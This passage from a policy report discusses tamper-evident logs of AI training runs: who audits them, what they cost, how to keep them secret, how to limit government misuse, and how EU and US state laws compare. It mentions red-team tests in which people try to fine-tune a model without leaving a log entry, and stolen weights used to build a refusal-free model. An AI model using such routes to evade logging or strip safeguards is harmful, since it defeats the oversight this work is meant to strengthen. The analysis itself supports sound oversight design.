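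A law could adopt the EU's procedure for choosing who evaluates AI models and use it to choose who audits run logs each year. Under that procedure, the European Commission can appoint experts from a standing list or directly from its scientific panel, and the developer may only submit reasoned objections.

Regulators could also test the logging system by attacking it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that US intelligence agencies have teams try to break into AI developers' infrastructure. One team could have an ordinary engineer's access and another an executive's, and each could try to fine-tune a harmless model without leaving a log entry. This would reveal more about the log than reading the policies that describe it.

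### What it would cost

The basic log costs little to store and compute. If a large cluster runs 500,000 jobs a year and each entry takes two kilobytes, the log for the year is one gigabyte, and calculating the hashes takes seconds. The larger expense would be staff to explain gaps, keep the inventory current and deal with auditors.

Producing evidence for every training step could be expensive. Liu and Sharma measured overheads of up to 19%, which would add $19 million to a $100 million run if the percentage stayed the same at that scale. Cankaya thinks verification will be acceptable only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. A sensible law would therefore require entries and hashes for all covered runs, but replay for only a small sample.

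Developers could fairly object that a detailed rule would lock in today's methods. Schedulers and training techniques change quickly, and an obsolete format would add work without adding evidence. Legislators could require that an outsider be able to detect any later change to the logs, and leave the format to a technical standard.

### Secrets and thieves

A run log contains valuable secrets. A competitor could learn from it which experiments a company had abandoned and how much compute each project was getting, and a thief could learn where the model weights are stored. The risk is greater if one regulator holds every developer's log.

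Depositing only hashes avoids most of this danger, provided the developer does it properly. Someone with the hash of a short, predictable entry could guess the contents, hash the guess and see whether the hashes match. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this. Sending a hash every hour, whether or not anything has happened, also stops outsiders from inferring when the company is busy.

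Inspections are harder to make safe because somebody eventually has to examine the contents, but software can limit what that person learns. Lawfare, which publishes analysis of national security law, describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which both sides could inspect the code used for a check. Unlike a human inspector, such code retains only what it is designed to keep. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes ways to show that a data centre did no frontier training without revealing confidential information about its other work.

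If officials need the log itself, they could read it on the company's premises and keep a hash of what they saw. The *Transparency Chapter* of the EU's Code notes that officials who receive model documentation must protect it with adequate cybersecurity. A law would need a similar duty for logs, but that duty would not remove the need to collect less.

### A government that misuses its access

The most serious objection is that people may need protection from the government itself. Officials could use the logs to favour one company over another, identify employees who had worked on something politically unwelcome, or find an obedient model and demand it for themselves. Forethought's argument about small groups seizing power through AI applies to people in government as well as in companies.

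Dividing access to the log reduces the risk that the government will misuse it. The regulator could hold hashes of the log, the company could keep the readable version, and a court could have the power to order it opened. Every official who opened it would leave an entry in a chain that both the company and the court could check. The government could then not misuse the log without other people's cooperation, and neither could the company falsify it.

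This doesn't protect against a government that controls the courts, or one that orders a company to hand over its models. But such a government could learn much of what it wanted by questioning the company's engineers, so the log would add only moderately to its power. Access to weights, which the EU regulation already allows for evaluations, is a stronger reason for caution. Someone who stole the weights could use them to make a refusal-free model, whereas a stolen log would only reveal that one exists.

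### Which of these features the laws have

The table includes provisions in New York and Illinois that have yet to take effect.

| Feature | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to log every covered run | No | No | No | No |
| Tamper-evident format | No; the Code mentions only "unintended alterations" | No | No | No |
| Evidence held outside the company | Compiled documentation only | Published and filed documents only | Published and filed documents only | The same, and a redacted audit report |
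| Log compared with computing capacity | No; providers estimate total training compute | No | No | Not required, though an auditor might do it |
| Gaps in logging are violations | No | Only if the developer's framework promises continuous logging | As in California | As in California |
| Notice before logging stops | No; the Commission can have logging of its own access disabled | No | No | No |
| Named officers certify completeness | No | No | No | No; the lead auditor signs the audit report |
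| Checker the developer does not choose | Yes, when the Commission evaluates a model | No | No | No; the auditor is independent, but the developer chooses |
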